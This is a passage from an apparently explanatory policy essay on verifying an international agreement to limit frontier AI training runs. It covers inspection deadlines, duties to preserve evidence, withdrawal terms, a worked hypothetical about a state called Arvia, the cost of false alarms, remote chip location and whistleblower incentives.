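The early steps are automatic because they are small and easy to reverse, while the most damaging step needs a vote. None of the steps requires proof that the state trained a banned model. The chip embargo would matter less to a country that makes its own chips or controls the companies that design them. If the dispute is with the United States or China, a better response might be for the other country to close one comparable site to inspectors until the dispute ends.

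The draft treaty also has graded measures, from extra monitoring and the surrender of hardware to sanctions. The Council needs consensus for these too, so either power could block measures against itself. A state could still act alone on credible evidence of a violation, with sanctions first and cyberattacks or military strikes as a last resort. Scher and colleagues cite the 1998 bombing of Iraq and the 2025 strikes on Iran as precedents, but inspectors lost access after each.

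### How the rights end

Under the JCPOA, the strongest penalty was due to expire five years before the access procedure it supported. In an AI agreement, the penalty and the procedure should expire together, and an access request made before they expire should remain valid afterwards.

The draft treaty has no end date. A state that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, remove or disable its large groups of AI chips. A government that had decided to leave would probably resist this. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) recommends an agreement with a fixed period instead, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for relaxing the limits. States could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is roughly how long the fastest frontier data centre so far took to build.

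A shorter notice period may make a state more willing to join, but it leaves less time to detect preparations for a banned run. Either notice period is longer than the 60 days in the table, so a state could not escape a pending request by announcing its withdrawal. Finke also warns that developers might use the last months of a fixed term to prepare for expansion. Inspectors would therefore need their full rights until the term ends.

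### An invented case

Suppose an imaginary country, Arvia, has joined an agreement that bans training runs above 10^24 operations. An informant reports that a data centre with 10,000 H100 chips has just finished a banned run lasting ten days. Each chip can perform at most 989 trillion operations per second, and suppose the run achieved 40% of that. Ten days are 864,000 seconds, so the total is:

10,000 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.4 × 864,000 ≈ 3.4 × 10^24 operations

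That is more than three times the limit. The operator normally deletes network traffic records after seven days and job logs, which record what each chip was doing, after 21 days. Every night it sends the inspectorate a digital fingerprint of the logs. On day 0, the day after the run ended, inspectors ask to enter. Arvia refuses, saying the site also handles classified work.

Under a 24-day rule without a preservation duty, Arvia negotiates for 14 days, a commission orders entry on day 21, and Arvia opens the doors on day 24, having met every deadline. Routine deletion erases the last relevant traffic records on day 6 and the last job logs on day 20. The chips could also perform another 8.2 × 10^24 operations while the inspectors wait.

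Under the alternative rule, Arvia must stop all deletion on day 0 and must not start any new large runs. It has 72 hours to agree on how to protect its classified work. The table shows what inspectors would find under each rule, including if Arvia secretly ignored the preservation duty.

| Evidence | Day 24, no preservation duty | Hour 72, duty obeyed | Hour 72, duty secretly broken |
|---|---|---|---|
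| Job logs | None | All ten days of the run | Perhaps none, but the fingerprints expose the loss |
| Traffic records | None | The last seven days of the run | Perhaps none |
| Models | Whatever Arvia chooses to show | Every version still saved on day 0, though copies may exist elsewhere | Perhaps only harmless ones |
| Electricity readings from the grid company | Complete | Complete | Complete |
| Chips | Probably nearly all | All | Probably nearly all |
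| Staff | 24 days to agree on a story | Three days | Three days |

The electricity readings show that the site was busy for ten days, but not whether it was training a model or serving customers. After 24 days inspectors would have little other evidence, and Arvia could blame the missing records on its ordinary deletion policy. The delay would also hurt an innocent Arvia because, like Iraq, it would lack the records that could clear it.

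If Arvia obeys the preservation duty, inspectors can compare the logs with the saved models and rerun parts of the work. If it deletes the logs, inspectors may never learn what Arvia trained at the site, but they can prove within three days that it broke the rules. If it still refuses entry after 72 hours, it must switch off the chips on day 4, and inspectors can check this from the electricity readings. Under the JCPOA's timetable, a complainant could not have brought back UN sanctions over a missed deadline before day 54.

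The ban on new training matters even during the shorter wait, because in 72 hours this data centre could perform about 1.03 × 10^24 operations, enough for another banned run.

### Would powerful states accept it?

Iraq accepted inspectors after a military defeat. No one expects the United States or China to accept them that way, but powerful states have accepted inspections without being defeated. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes START I, under which the United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear forces. The treaty allowed inspectors to visit at short notice over suspect activities and to be permanently present at some facilities. Both countries gave up the same secrecy, which made the terms easier to accept.

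Such arrangements are fragile. Russia halted inspections under a later treaty, New START, in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both countries said they would keep to the limits on warheads, but inspectors could no longer check that they did. The United States rejected a proposal for verifying the ban on biological weapons because it feared the proposal would expose companies' secrets, and AI developers would probably raise the same objection.

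Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty does not exist. Baker found that the strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones, so governments might begin with chip counts and add rights of entry later. This is more realistic than asking for UNSCOM's powers at the start, though the system might never get stronger.

### False alarms, spying and escalation

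Short deadlines leave less time to check a tip, and a rival might request inspections to disrupt a competitor or look around its buildings. The draft treaty allows at most 20 challenge inspections per country each year. The direct cost of a false alarm is modest. At $2 per chip-hour, a rental price that Baker and colleagues use, stopping all 10,000 chips costs:

- **72 hours:** 10,000 × 72 × $2 = $1.44 million
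- **24 days:** 10,000 × 576 × $2 = $11.5 million

Twenty 72-hour stops a year would cost about $29 million at a site whose chips are worth roughly $300 million. If a site must pause while it waits, a short limit on the wait therefore makes false alarms cheaper. The cost would be ten times higher at a site with 100,000 chips. These estimates exclude the cost of angry customers and lost research time. A single model stolen through espionage might be worth more than years of pauses would cost. Managed access would reduce the risk of espionage once the equipment for it exists.

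Automatic penalties might also lead a state to leave the agreement, as Iran's reaction to snapback suggests. Small penalties that end once inspectors are let in give a government less reason to leave, but they cannot stop one that has already decided to.

### Monitoring without entry

Inspectors would depend less on a government's permission to enter if they could check more from outside. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates as highly effective and not invasive a method of locating chips in which a trusted server sends a chip a signal and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within two thousandths of a second can be at most 300 kilometres away. The method narrows down where the chip is but does not show what it is computing. The paper rates remote video inspections as less effective, and inspectors need access to set them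 up.

Baker and colleagues would rely mainly on security features in chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, power sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence, with inspections of suspected hidden sites as a supplement. Much of the hardware still needs development, and a government could disconnect or tamper with it, as apparently happened to UNSCOM's cameras. But if a sensor stops transmitting, inspectors know immediately and can ask for an explanation before the older records expire.

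Whistleblowers can report violations even when a government refuses inspectors all access. Wasil and colleagues note that defectors exposed the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, which had gone undetected under the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty with no formal inspections. The draft treaty would cancel confidentiality agreements that stop employees from reporting violations, and would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Scher also suggests rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Rewards could encourage false reports, so Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when inspectors can confirm the allegation independently.
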